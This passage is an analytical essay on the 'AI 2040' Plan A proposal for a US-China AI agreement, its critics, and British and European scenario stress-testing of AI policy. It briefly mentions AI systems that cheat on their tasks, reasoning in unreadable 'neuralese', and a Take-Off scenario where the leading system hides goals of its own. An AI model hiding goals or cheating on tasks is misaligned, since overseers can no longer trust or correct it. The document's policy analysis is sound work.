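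Larsen (2026) asked other people to help with this in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, posted the day after publication. He wrote that nobody had publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, and that he wanted many competing scenarios. Supporters of a shutdown would probably write a better Plan S than people who prefer something else.

### A hidden Chinese project

In the branch that tests the agreement most directly, China signs and then cheats as much as it can. The group estimates that China could hide roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. That is one in every 400 of the roughly 200 million the world has in early 2029. Alexander applies the 98.5 percent figure to China's own chips, which is consistent with the group's estimate if China has about 33 million, a sixth of the world's total.

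The group calculates that a hidden project with half a million chips would have about thirty times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. It couldn't grow much, because inspectors would be watching the factories. It also couldn't easily use the expert-level systems that remained legal to do its research, because the companies running them would have to monitor what people used them for. Alexander reports that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, and it would have to stay secret the whole time.

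The group estimates a chance of about 10 percent or slightly less that a secret project will build AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task before 2040 without being discovered. This makes cheating a much smaller danger than the collapse of the agreement, which the group thinks is about as likely as not. The risk of cheating is also why the plan doesn't last longer. Hidden chips become more dangerous each year as researchers find ways to do more with less compute, so the two countries need to finish their work on alignment before a small secret project can catch up.

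The estimate of half a million chips deserves some suspicion. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Many of these chips may be in large data centres that China would declare under an agreement, so they would not count as hidden, and the oldest would be wearing out by 2029. But the smuggling shows that foreign governments can lose track of chips on this scale, and that sales records are a poor guide to where some chips end up.

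If China hid 1.6 million chips instead of 500,000, the project would still have only about a tenth of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal. That seems like too little to win quickly, though it would certainly shorten the decade. A software breakthrough would matter more, because if someone found a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, 500,000 could be plenty. The team answers that such leaps have been rare, and that people have long tried to copy the brain's efficiency without success. The plan depends on this remaining true for over a decade, with far more researchers, and eventually expert-level AI, working on the problem.

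Some readers thought the agreement itself would give countries a reason to cheat. A project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute would have no chance in an open race, but if America has promised to stay below a ceiling, the same project only has to get past that ceiling. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that each country can always gain power by secretly building something more capable than the agreement allows. The commenter thought that making both governments more afraid of AI wouldn't help, because they would agree on a lower ceiling and then cheat on that. Another reader replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that it is a different reason for expecting the treaty to hold.

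The objection is right that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, at least if a government thinks it can control what it builds. The plan relies on making cheating a bad bet. With a 10 percent chance of success, China would risk losing its legal data centres and its share of the benefits, and might also provoke a war. Yet a 10 percent chance of dominating the world might appeal to some leaders. Cheating would be more attractive if they doubted that an American president would bomb a Chinese data centre over an ambiguous inspection report. The president responds well in the scenario because of the rule about American wisdom, so it doesn't test how well the threat would deter cheating under an indecisive president.

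In July, Kokotajlo offered a different kind of partial answer. He told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argued that Chinese developers mostly build on American progress, so slowing the Americans slows them too. If he is right, a cheating China would have less to copy and would have to do more of the research itself. The argument is weaker once Plan A is in force, because companies would then be publishing their research, and researchers on a secret project could read it. That is another reason the plan needs regulators to slow the improvement of algorithms, since publication would otherwise help cheaters as well as safety researchers.

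### The forecast moves to 2027

In July, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly. The group reported a much larger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI and employ the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

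The main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because AI is helping. The group calculates that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the group had estimated less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November, even using the most aggressive version of its model.

*AI 2040* places the deal in 2029 and 2030. If the new forecast is right, the deal would come at least two years after the systems it is meant to keep from running out of control. The authors had partly prepared for this in July, when they said that they had chosen definite dates because a concrete scenario needs them, and that they wanted governments to act soon because nobody knew how much time was left. The new forecast affects the parts of the plan that take time, but it doesn't refute the reasoning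 about chips or incentives.

Verification is the most obvious of these. If engineers started a crash programme now and needed one to two years, the verification equipment would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028. Two governments that wanted an agreement in early 2027 would have to rely on cruder checks, such as finding the large data centres and confirming that they had shut down. Checking that a data centre is off is much easier than checking that it is doing only permitted research. A temporary halt could therefore start before the full agreement, but the gradual, supervised progress that Plan A recommends would have to come later.

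In the November update, Lifland and colleagues do call for an industry-wide pause first, or at least a substantial slowdown, and then an international agreement. That fits Kokotajlo's earlier advice to regulate at home before inviting China to join. But the 2029 story doesn't address the problems this order raises. Someone would have to stop the American companies without a finished treaty, and keep them stopped while China decided what to do. The decision would also fall to the current president instead of one elected in 2028 after a campaign about AI. The group should probably write that scenario next, because much of the original plan now depends on the pause or slowdown lasting until there is an agreement.

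If American companies are within months of automating their research, China has even more reason to prefer a tie. But by signing, the United States would give up what looked like imminent victory, and of all the choices in the scenario, this is the one the real U.S. government is least likely to make.

The estimate for the hidden project changes too. There are fewer chips now than there would be in 2029, so hiding the same share would give China fewer. But the original calculation assumes the secret project starts with software from before an intelligence explosion. Lifland and colleagues warn that if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training it, and maybe the weights as well. A secret project that started with a stolen superhuman researcher would need far less than a decade. The 10 percent estimate would only apply if the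 agreement took effect before anyone built such a system.

The shared ceiling would still be useful, but it would have to start much lower relative to what companies can do. In the scenario, governments raise it gradually during the early 2030s, which gives other companies time to catch up and everyone time to adjust. If AI can do all white-collar work by 2028, governments would have no room left to raise the ceiling gradually. They would have to freeze development at or below the level the leading laboratories had already reached, and use the following years to spread that technology and make it safe.

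The steps that don't need China's agreement hold up best. Kokotajlo's list from July includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the share of compute that companies may use for research, for example to 20 percent, with the rest serving customers. A government could start on any of these while diplomats were still negotiating the agreement, and a limit on research compute would slow the process that made the group change its forecast. Engineers can also start on the monitoring equipment, which would need to work before the pause broke down. Nobody knows how long the pause would last.

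## What did critics find once the plan was public?

The day after Plan A's release, Larsen cited critiques of it by Tom Davidson and Richard Ngo in his list of further work. Many other critiques followed. Critics often pointed out that the plan lacked a mechanism it needed, or rejected one of its premises, but few found mistakes in it. Some thought the plan's downsides would be too great even if it worked.

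### How fast the race would restart

Davidson, who studies how quickly AI could speed up its own development, compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry tinder. The plan holds back software while companies keep adding chips, which developers could use to race if the agreement collapsed.

His arithmetic starts from one of the plan's own supplements, in which the world's stock of AI compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 through 2033. By the start of 2033, three years of growth add up to 2.1 orders of magnitude, or roughly 100 times as much compute. One more year at that rate and six years at about 0.2 add another 1.9, so by 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as when the deal began.

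Davidson then uses the authors' estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such increases make it 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. Four make it 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster, which he rounds to 600.

Larsen's estimate is slightly different, with a best guess that a tenth of the compute would make the explosion six times slower and an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. The table repeats Davidson's calculation with these figures and shows how long an explosion that would have taken a year would take instead.

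| Speed-up per tenfold increase in compute | If the deal collapses in 2033 | If the deal collapses in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (low end of the range) | 12 times faster: 30 days | 150 times faster: 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson's sum) | 25 times faster: 15 days | 625 times faster: 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen's best guess) | 36 times faster: 10 days | 1,296 times faster: 7 hours |
| 8 (high end of the range) | 64 times faster: 6 days | 4,096 times faster: 2 hours |

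The 2040 column deserves little trust. Larsen estimated the effect of researchers losing compute, but the table applies that estimate to gains in compute, four times in a row. A shortage of chips is the main constraint on researchers with a tenth as many, but those with 10,000 times as many will run into other limits. Errors also compound, so although 8 is little more than twice 3.5, the results differ by a factor of 27 after four multiplications.

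One reader of Davidson's critique pointed out such a limit. More chips can't shorten some steps, such as a week's wait to see how an attempt turned out. Suppose such waits made up only a twentieth of the original year, or about 18 days. The explosion could then never run more than 20 times faster, however many chips there were. It would be about 11 times faster in 2033 and 19 times faster in 2040. For it to run close to 600 times faster, the unavoidable waits in the whole year could total no more than a few hours.

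Davidson's warning still holds after this correction, because an explosion that takes three weeks is much too fast for governments to supervise. Kokotajlo doesn't dispute that the time needed to reach superintelligence would shrink. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of a developer that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and perhaps a month away in 2033. The calculation also leaves out two dangers that Davidson describes separately. Companies would have published many algorithms that regulators then banned, so a cheater could use them all at once. And by the late 2030s, many more companies and countries would have enough chips to start an explosion.

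Kokotajlo argues that people would at least understand AI better by then, so if the deal collapsed, the world would be no worse off than if it had never made it. That seems right if the explosion would have been fast anyway. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept it slow, Plan A could create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

The disputed estimate also affects how dangerous cheating would be. At Larsen's best guess, a hidden project with a thirtieth of the leaders' compute would work about 14 times more slowly, which fits the plan's claim that it would need more than a decade to do what the leaders could have done in a year. If the estimate were 3.5, the project would need about six years, and at 8 it would need about twenty-two. So if compute matters less than the plan's estimate implies, hidden projects are more dangerous and a collapse is less dangerous, and the reverse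 is true if compute matters more.

### Who would destroy the data centres?

The authors' main answer to the tinder problem is the threat of destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a coded message.

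Davidson doubts that this would be quick enough. If inspectors needed several days to notice a violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the cheater might have copied its models' weights to somewhere safe. The cheater could also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand and fly in troops to guard the data centres. Other countries would complicate matters. Once Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach but not America's, so America would have to trust China to destroy them.

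Kokotajlo has a good answer about how cheating would be detected. Companies would publish logs of their research in real time, and their competitors would have a strong incentive to read them. He told 80,000 Hours that a government relying on monthly inspections would give a company a month to cheat between inspections.

Davidson worries most that nobody would carry out the threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps a country from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect the cheater. If the United States broke the agreement, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that the Americans would then destroy China's. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, or the Americans could quickly rebuild.

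Doing this would also put China further behind in AI. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. But the threat doesn't cover the chips that countries keep in "cold storage", which are divided in roughly the pre-deal proportions, with 80 percent held by the United States and 8 percent by China. If both sides destroyed everything else, China would go from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much.

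Kokotajlo replies that the cost ought to be enormous, because otherwise governments might destroy each other's data centres over a tariff. He also describes a case in which the threat would fail. In it, a new American president is enthusiastic about AI, researchers have made some real progress on alignment, and American companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but not enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks even this would be much safer than the present race, because people would have had years to study the problem and the other governments would have acted if the danger had looked bad enough.

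This assumes that governments' fear matches the real danger. Kokotajlo's own greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve a dangerous system by mistake. If regulators can make that mistake about a company in their own country, foreign governments can make it too. Davidson has the stronger case here, because the threat might deter an open attempt to take over the world but probably wouldn't stop a reckless project with a plausible safety argument. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval, which would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm disastrous.

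His other suggestion is to reverse the plan, so that governments ban new chip factories and data centres and let software improve slowly. If the agreement then collapsed, developers would have only their existing chips, and making more would take time. One person who helped produce *AI 2040* thought that in many cases heavy restrictions on chip supply could by themselves provide 15 to 30 extra years.

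The drawback of limiting chips is that some safety methods use a lot of compute. Developers with plenty of chips can use large models that reason in words people can read, but with fewer chips they would look for more efficient designs, including ones that reason in "neuralese", strings of internal numbers that people can't read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Kokotajlo called Davidson's version "very reasonable" and said he would be very happy with it. He prefers his own plan because nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and because a safe method might need ten times as much compute as a dangerous one. Larsen thought limits on chips would be easier to enforce, and he put this version on his list of scenarios somebody should write.

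Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, though he leans towards starting with software. The choice depends largely on how long the agreement would last. Since the authors give it about an even chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040, it seems unwise to build 10,000 times as much compute in the meantime.

### Half a deal

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued that the plan contains only half of a deal. It explains in detail how governments would monitor each other's computers and could destroy them, but says very little about how the governments would agree on what to allow.

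In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let AI systems acquire new abilities after their release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and eventually Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. 1a3orn asked whether the authors wanted "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and pointed out that international agreements are usually meant to narrow such arguments in advance, as the World Trade Organization's procedure for trade disputes is supposed to do.

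Kokotajlo replied for the AI Futures Project that the group had debated how much structure to impose and still thought it had chosen well. He invited better ideas, and argued that even governments improvising case by case would be an improvement if they could see each other's research. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would stop governments from signing. Each would be giving a rival the power to cripple its economy, and the rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. China might do so if its own economy depended less on chips, or an unstable American president might do so on a whim. 1a3orn also argued that the warning signs would be much less clear than in nuclear deterrence, because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the evidence of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagree.

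The gap is hard to fill, because two countries can't settle a disagreement by majority vote and neither would want to give an outsider the deciding vote. It might help if the two governments agreed that any new training method stays banned until both approve it, so that a deadlock would cause a delay rather than a crisis. The country that was behind could abuse its veto to stall the other, but a government could at least see that risk before it signed.

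### Publishing the research

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, welcomed the proposal that companies publish almost all of their AI research. She had just spent months on a METR report about the risk of AI companies losing control of their systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part, but METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it couldn't just ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a few people at METR could see and discuss all the information. One employee, who was testing a company's defences from the inside, spent three weeks hiding his progress from his manager.

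If companies had to publish their research, outsiders could find problems they hadn't known to ask about and check directly whether a company was following a rule. This is useful evidence in the plan's favour, because Cotra knows from experience how little outsiders can do under the present arrangements. But she expects that evaluators will probably have to make do with more limited outside audits, because full publication would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China.

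The authors disagree about how much full transparency matters. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he had pushed for it when some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He ranks it as the second most important part of the plan and probably the least likely to happen. In the comments on *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group's reply to a critic at Google DeepMind, Larsen told a reader that the plan doesn't depend on it. Kokotajlo's answer to Davidson about detecting violations does depend on it, even if the plan as a whole may not.

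In the same comments, a reader disputed a related claim by the group, that publishing code and training data would help people audit a model more than publishing its weights. The reader said that the best available methods for catching a model that cheats on its tasks mostly need the weights. The author who replied still leaned toward the group's view but admitted that the original passage was somewhat misleading. Under the plan, most of the training data would stay in a closed database that only AI systems could inspect in full.

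### Premises that more detail can't settle

The authors expect China to want a deal because it is behind. 1a3orn was less confident, arguing that the American lead was perhaps eight months and might shrink, and that eight months might not be enough to dominate the world. Even if it were, Chinese leaders might not realise this, because they govern a rising country that already leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. Kokotajlo conceded that if China caught up, the argument for why it would sign would be much weaker, but said that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. 1a3orn accepted this, but it only partly answers the objection, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

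The United States and China would also have to agree on how to divide the chips. Davidson worries that Plan A brings China too close to the United States in the AI race, so that if the deal broke down, China might win and a single dictator might rule the world. Yishan, a commentator whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks China might accept equality but would never sign an agreement that kept America ahead. Plan A keeps America ahead in compute. If Washington shares Davidson's worry and Yishan is right about Beijing, there may be no division both would accept, at least without large concessions on other subjects.

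Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting AI development, called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had ever seen. He still prefers Plan S, the shutdown. Plan A relies on people and expert-level AI systems to solve alignment together, but Soares expects them to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably to give up on building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen to it. He doesn't think trying Plan A would necessarily be fatal, because the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown.

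Kokotajlo partly agrees. He said that anyone who is really afraid of mistakes by regulators should prefer Plan S. A longer scenario wouldn't settle whether Soares is right, because whoever writes it decides whether the alignment research succeeds.

One reader found a weakness in the authors' short version of Plan S. That version lets chip factories keep expanding slowly under regulation, so developers would have far more compute whenever the shutdown ended. Davidson raised the same objection, and the proposal to destroy the factories would address it.

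The broadest disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought that opposing Plan A made complete sense if AI was a normal technology, but no sense if superintelligence was possible by 2030. He didn't know which was true. He suggested that the two sides agree in advance on events that would make everyone more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 percent. Mowshowitz liked this in theory but doubted that anyone would keep the agreement, since people had already rushed past several supposed red lines. Such a list would still be worth writing, if only to find out which critics would name anything that could change their minds.

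### Objections that would remain if the plan worked

1a3orn's third objection concerns surveillance. The plan's inspection equipment would let governments read what passes through data centres, and the authors expect nearly all business and politics to depend on AI by then. The plan would allow some services to run without storing users' conversations, but it limits the number of chips they may use. The worldwide caps are 100,000 H100-equivalents with a full privacy guarantee, 100 million with a partial one and 100 billion with none, so only about one chip in a million would offer full privacy. The plan would also ban new advanced models with open weights, which people can run on computers they control. 1a3orn added that the authors had devised elaborate threats to keep governments from leaving the agreement, but nothing similar to make them respect privacy.

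Kokotajlo argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except Plan S, because under those alternatives fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open weights and with far more private computing. Another defender said that the American government can already obtain conversations with most commercial AI systems. A reader objected that the government normally needs a legal reason to demand them, which is a real safeguard even if officials sometimes lie. The plan would give the government access through the hardware instead.

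1a3orn is right that the privacy rules need a means of enforcement. The tightest limits should probably be removed if the plan can work without them. But part of the disagreement would remain. One of the plan's authors admitted that allowing open weights would probably let terrorists engineer pandemics eventually, and could only hope that the world's defences would be good enough by then. Someone who fears governments more than terrorists will choose differently, and they can't settle that disagreement by calculating compute.

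Séb Krier, who leads policy development on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, objects to any comprehensive plan. He thinks societies learn by trial and error, and that governments should keep their options open except on narrow dangers such as biological weapons. He also thinks Plan A would give governments the means for repression, through taps on computer networks and the power to shut down most of the compute used for training. He adds that researchers learned a great deal by building better models, and would have been far worse off if they had stopped at GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019.

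The group responded by accusing him of misrepresenting the plan. It argued that Plan A allows more trial and error, because researchers would have ten extra years to experiment on AI systems instead of a few months. It added that the president can already interfere with AI companies in many ways, and that publication would let everyone else see what the government sees.

Some of the charges of misrepresentation are fair. Krier wrote that the authors saw the lack of a world regulator as a fundamental problem, when they had mentioned it as a limit that the plan had to work within. He also attributed to them the view that AI companies would keep all the profits. But other items on the group's list are ordinary disagreements. Krier thinks the plan fixes too much in advance and amounts to nationalising the industry in practice, and a careful reader could come to the same conclusion. Several readers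 said the response blurred this difference, and one found it so angry that it made them think better of Krier. When a commenter asked which quotations were false and which were only opinions, an author looked again and said all of them were misleading to varying degrees, which didn't answer the question.

The two sides also mean different things by "trial and error". The authors mostly mean experiments on AI systems, and they are right that a slower pace would allow many more of them. Krier also means experiments with rules and institutions. Plan A would allow some of these, since each country would regulate its own companies, but all countries would share one ceiling, so nobody could see how a country without it would fare.

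Krier's alternative also has a gap, because there may not be time to learn from an error if superintelligence arrives within a few years. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo wanted Plan A to serve as a "floor", so that people would ask where any other proposal leads and whether that outcome is at least as good. Krier doesn't describe where his alternative would lead. He sees less need to because he doubts that AI will develop as the authors expect, for instance that American economic growth will reach 50 percent in 2032.

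### Forecast or hope

Some readers, including the former OpenAI researcher Ngo, couldn't tell which parts of *AI 2040* were forecasts and which were hopes. In the story, humanity hands control of the world to AI systems in 2040. In his critique, *Selective Optimism*, Ngo asked whether this was the best future the authors could imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one people could most easily be persuaded to aim for. 1a3orn had the same trouble with the body of countries that oversees the agreement, because it makes wise decisions throughout the story but has no procedure that would lead it to do so.

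Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about this. His rule is that everything outside the main recommendations is a prediction, but some parts of the story mix the two. For example, the citizen's dividend eventually goes to people all over the world, but foreigners get less than Americans. The dividend is a recommendation, while the smaller payment to foreigners is a prediction about what Americans would accept. Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run. A reader couldn't work this out from the story, so Ngo's criticism still applies. The authors could fix much of the problem by marking such passages.

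Ngo also thought the scenario focused too much on rivalry with China and too little on domestic politics, which divided Americans even at the height of the Cold War. This criticism had more effect. Kokotajlo agreed that the scenario was "too DC-brained", because it assumed the United States wouldn't regulate its companies until China did the same, when many Americans already wanted regulation. He said feedback from various people had changed his mind about regulating at home first.

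### What the authors already knew

The authors already knew about most of these problems. Davidson had raised the problem of dry tinder in his comments on a draft, and Ngo had also helped criticise the plan while the group was writing it. The group had noticed before publication that readers might confuse forecasts with hopes. Kokotajlo said the group could have done more about this if it had delayed the launch.

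Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also said he had complained to the group in advance. In 2025, he, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had published an idea called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argued that countries could deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage one another's projects, and recommended building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. The section of *AI 2040* on destroying data centres closely resembles this idea but didn't mention it. Hendrycks wrote that in any other context this would be plagiarism. One author apologised for an oversight and promised a footnote. The omission doesn't affect whether the threat would work, but a citation would have led readers to an existing debate about this.

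Besides the footnote, the main change was Kokotajlo's new preference for regulating at home first. The rest became suggestions for other people to work on. Larsen's list includes full scenarios for regulating at home first and for limiting chips, studies of how often international agreements break down, and research on how the Chinese Communist Party would see a deal. Larsen also asks for a workable rule on persuasion by AI. The plan would tax such persuasion heavily, which Krier thought absurd and the authors don't much like either, because nobody has said exactly how helping people learn something differs from convincing them of it. Larsen wrote that the group was considering prizes for useful work on these questions. His list doesn't cover how the two governments would settle their disputes, but Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that the group might put more effort into that later.

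## How can a proposal be tested against several futures at once?

Plan A describes a future for governments to bring about, but most governments have too little influence to do that. Britain can't control whether AI progress slows down or whether the United States and China cooperate, so its officials want policies that would work either way. They can prepare one set of contrasting futures and test every proposal against it, instead of writing a new story for each proposal.

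### From thirty-two futures to five

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. The team began with five "critical uncertainties" (very important factors that nobody can predict): how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. The team then described two plausible extremes for each in 2030, which gives 32 combinations.

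The team checked every outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that couldn't plausibly occur together, which cut the 32 futures to 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The vote removed eight coherent futures, so a policy that fails only in one of those eight would appear to work.

The office made this set quickly, for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* warned that parts of it could soon be out of date. The June 2026 replacement has six uncertainties, because reviewers' comments led the team to separate how widely people use AI from what it does to their jobs. The team also scored each future from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty. The five futures are:

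- *Slow Burn*: progress slows after 2028, defences mostly keep up with attackers, and AI replaces few workers outside junior and routine roles.
- *Open Frontier*: progress slows just as much, but models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Many more companies and countries can compete, and criminals get better tools.
- *Augmented Growth*: AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and the economy booms.
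- *Transformation Economy*: AI is about as capable as in Augmented Growth, but it replaces large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go abroad.
- *Take-Off*: AI overtakes experts from 2029, and the leading system hides goals of its own.

In each of two pairs of futures, the level of AI capability is the same but the outcomes are very different. Comparing Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy, for instance, shows how much depends on whether employers use AI to help their staff or to replace them.

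The office left British policy out of the futures so that officials could test their own policies. This makes the futures somewhat gloomier than they should be, because a real government would react to mass unemployment. Other governments do act in these futures. In Take-Off, for example, the US government merges the leading American companies into a public-private partnership and decides who may use the best systems.

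The office also gave no probabilities, since probabilities can't remove deep uncertainty. More practically, officials who saw one future marked "50 percent" would probably plan for that one and skim the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of the same tendency to plan around comfortable futures that seem probable. Leaving out probabilities helps people find a policy's weaknesses, but an official with a limited budget can't decide which weaknesses are worth paying to fix, or how much to spend on guarding against Take-Off, without some idea of how likely each future is.

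### Running a policy through the set

Officials call this stress testing, or wind tunnelling, after the way engineers test aircraft. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024) provides a grid with policies down the side and scenarios across the top. In each cell, officials write "robust", "modify" or "will not work". To decide, they ask which features of that future would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change today.

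The table shows how a programme that retrains office workers who lose their jobs to AI might fare in several futures. The descriptions come from the British scenarios, but the verdicts are only illustrative.

| Future | What happens to workers | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow Burn | Job losses stay mostly among junior staff, but few new roles appear | Robust, on a small scale |
| Open Frontier | Considerable job losses, with modest economic growth | Modify: offer more places |
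| Augmented Growth | Some job losses, but many new roles appear | Robust |
| Transformation Economy | Only half of the people replaced find new work, mostly in jobs that need physical presence, manual skill or human contact | Modify: teach care work and skilled trades, and add income support |
| Take-Off | Again only half find new work, and most people can no longer contribute much through mental work | Will not work for office jobs |

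A failure in Take-Off would be worse than one in Slow Burn, so looking for changes that help in several futures is more useful than counting the verdicts. Teaching care work and skilled trades would help in the two worst futures and do little harm in the others. The programme would also be harder to fund in Transformation Economy, where income tax revenue falls and welfare costs rise just when the programme needs to grow.

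Officials should also ask how they would know which future they were heading towards. In this case they could watch entry-level recruitment, which collapses in the two worst futures. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) asks its officials to work out what would make a policy fail, and warns that people testing a policy are prone to confirmation bias. The obvious remedy is to have someone who dislikes the policy fill in the grid.

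### Forty options and seven evaluators

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used the same kind of test to choose among policies for Europe. The futures in CFG's *The future of AI* differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and speeds it up, and in whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. In Plateau, progress runs into technical limits. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete, and in Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a serious incident or a credible warning. In Takeoff, AI systems fully automate their own development. Each future has two possible endings.

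For CFG's *AI Preparedness*, staff collected more than forty policy options and kept twenty. Seven members of the CFG team independently scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty. They assessed robustness without a number, by considering how the option would do in each of the five futures and noting where it would be especially valuable and where it might backfire. They also said how confident they were in recommending each option and picked their ten favourites.

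CFG kept options that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to the evaluators' confidence and favourites. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular future, CFG marked the option as potentially controversial but did not automatically drop it. One option that did well was hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. Governments would need these experts to judge risks quickly in Takeoff, to design inspections in Diplomacy and to regulate dominant companies in Big AI, and the experts would still be somewhat useful in Plateau.

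CFG acknowledges that the scores are subjective and only indicative, but they may be even less reliable than that suggests. The report's summary and conclusion each list six "very urgent" options, but the lists differ. The summary includes hiring AI experts and making models harder to misuse, while the conclusion replaces these with simpler digital regulation and a stronger European position in semiconductors. All seven evaluators also worked for the organisation that wrote the futures and compiled the options, so they may have agreed because they shared the same assumptions.

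A larger problem is that CFG scored the options one at a time. It admits that its method doesn't capture how they depend on one another, yet it tells governments not to pick and choose, because leaving some out would undermine the whole. If so, a package of twenty robust options isn't necessarily robust. CFG could test this by scoring the whole package in each of the five futures, and then again without the options that are politically hardest to adopt.

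The twenty options are also rather bland. Half of them, such as integrating Europe's capital markets and reducing its dependence on imported energy, don't specifically concern AI. These may well be good ideas, but Europeans already had plenty of reasons to want them. The options are bland partly because the selection rules favour those that help in several futures and leave out those with prohibitive political barriers. Plan A would probably have failed on both counts.

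This matters most when one future is far worse than the rest. A government could adopt twenty measures that each help a little in every future and still have nothing that would save it in the Takeoff scenario. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sensibly recommends choosing measures that either are valuable in many futures or give cheap protection against the most severe ones. By the second standard, a government could justify paying for prototype equipment to monitor data centres even if it thought a treaty unlikely.

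### Choosing when no policy wins everywhere

Suppose a government is choosing between a verified agreement with a rival to limit AI, rules for its own companies only, and no new rules. Its officials score each policy from 0 to 100 in three futures. The scores below are invented. The numbers in brackets show regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a future than the best of the three policies does there.

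| Policy | Rival complies | Rival cheats | AI progress stalls | Worst score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verified agreement | 90 (0) | 30 (20) | 50 (30) | 30 | 30 |
| Domestic rules | 55 (35) | 50 (0) | 60 (20) | 50 | 35 |
| No new rules | 20 (70) | 40 (10) | 80 (0) | 20 | 70 |

Each policy is best in one future, so the choice depends on what the officials want to avoid. If they want the best worst case, they should choose domestic rules, which never score below 50. If they want the smallest maximum regret, they should choose the agreement, whose maximum regret is 30, compared with 35 and 70 for the other policies.

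The two methods disagree because regret counts missed opportunities, which the worst-case method ignores. For example, a government with only domestic rules would give up 35 points if the rival would have kept its word. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) compares regret to the judgement of people in the future, who ask what their predecessors would have chosen with perfect foresight.

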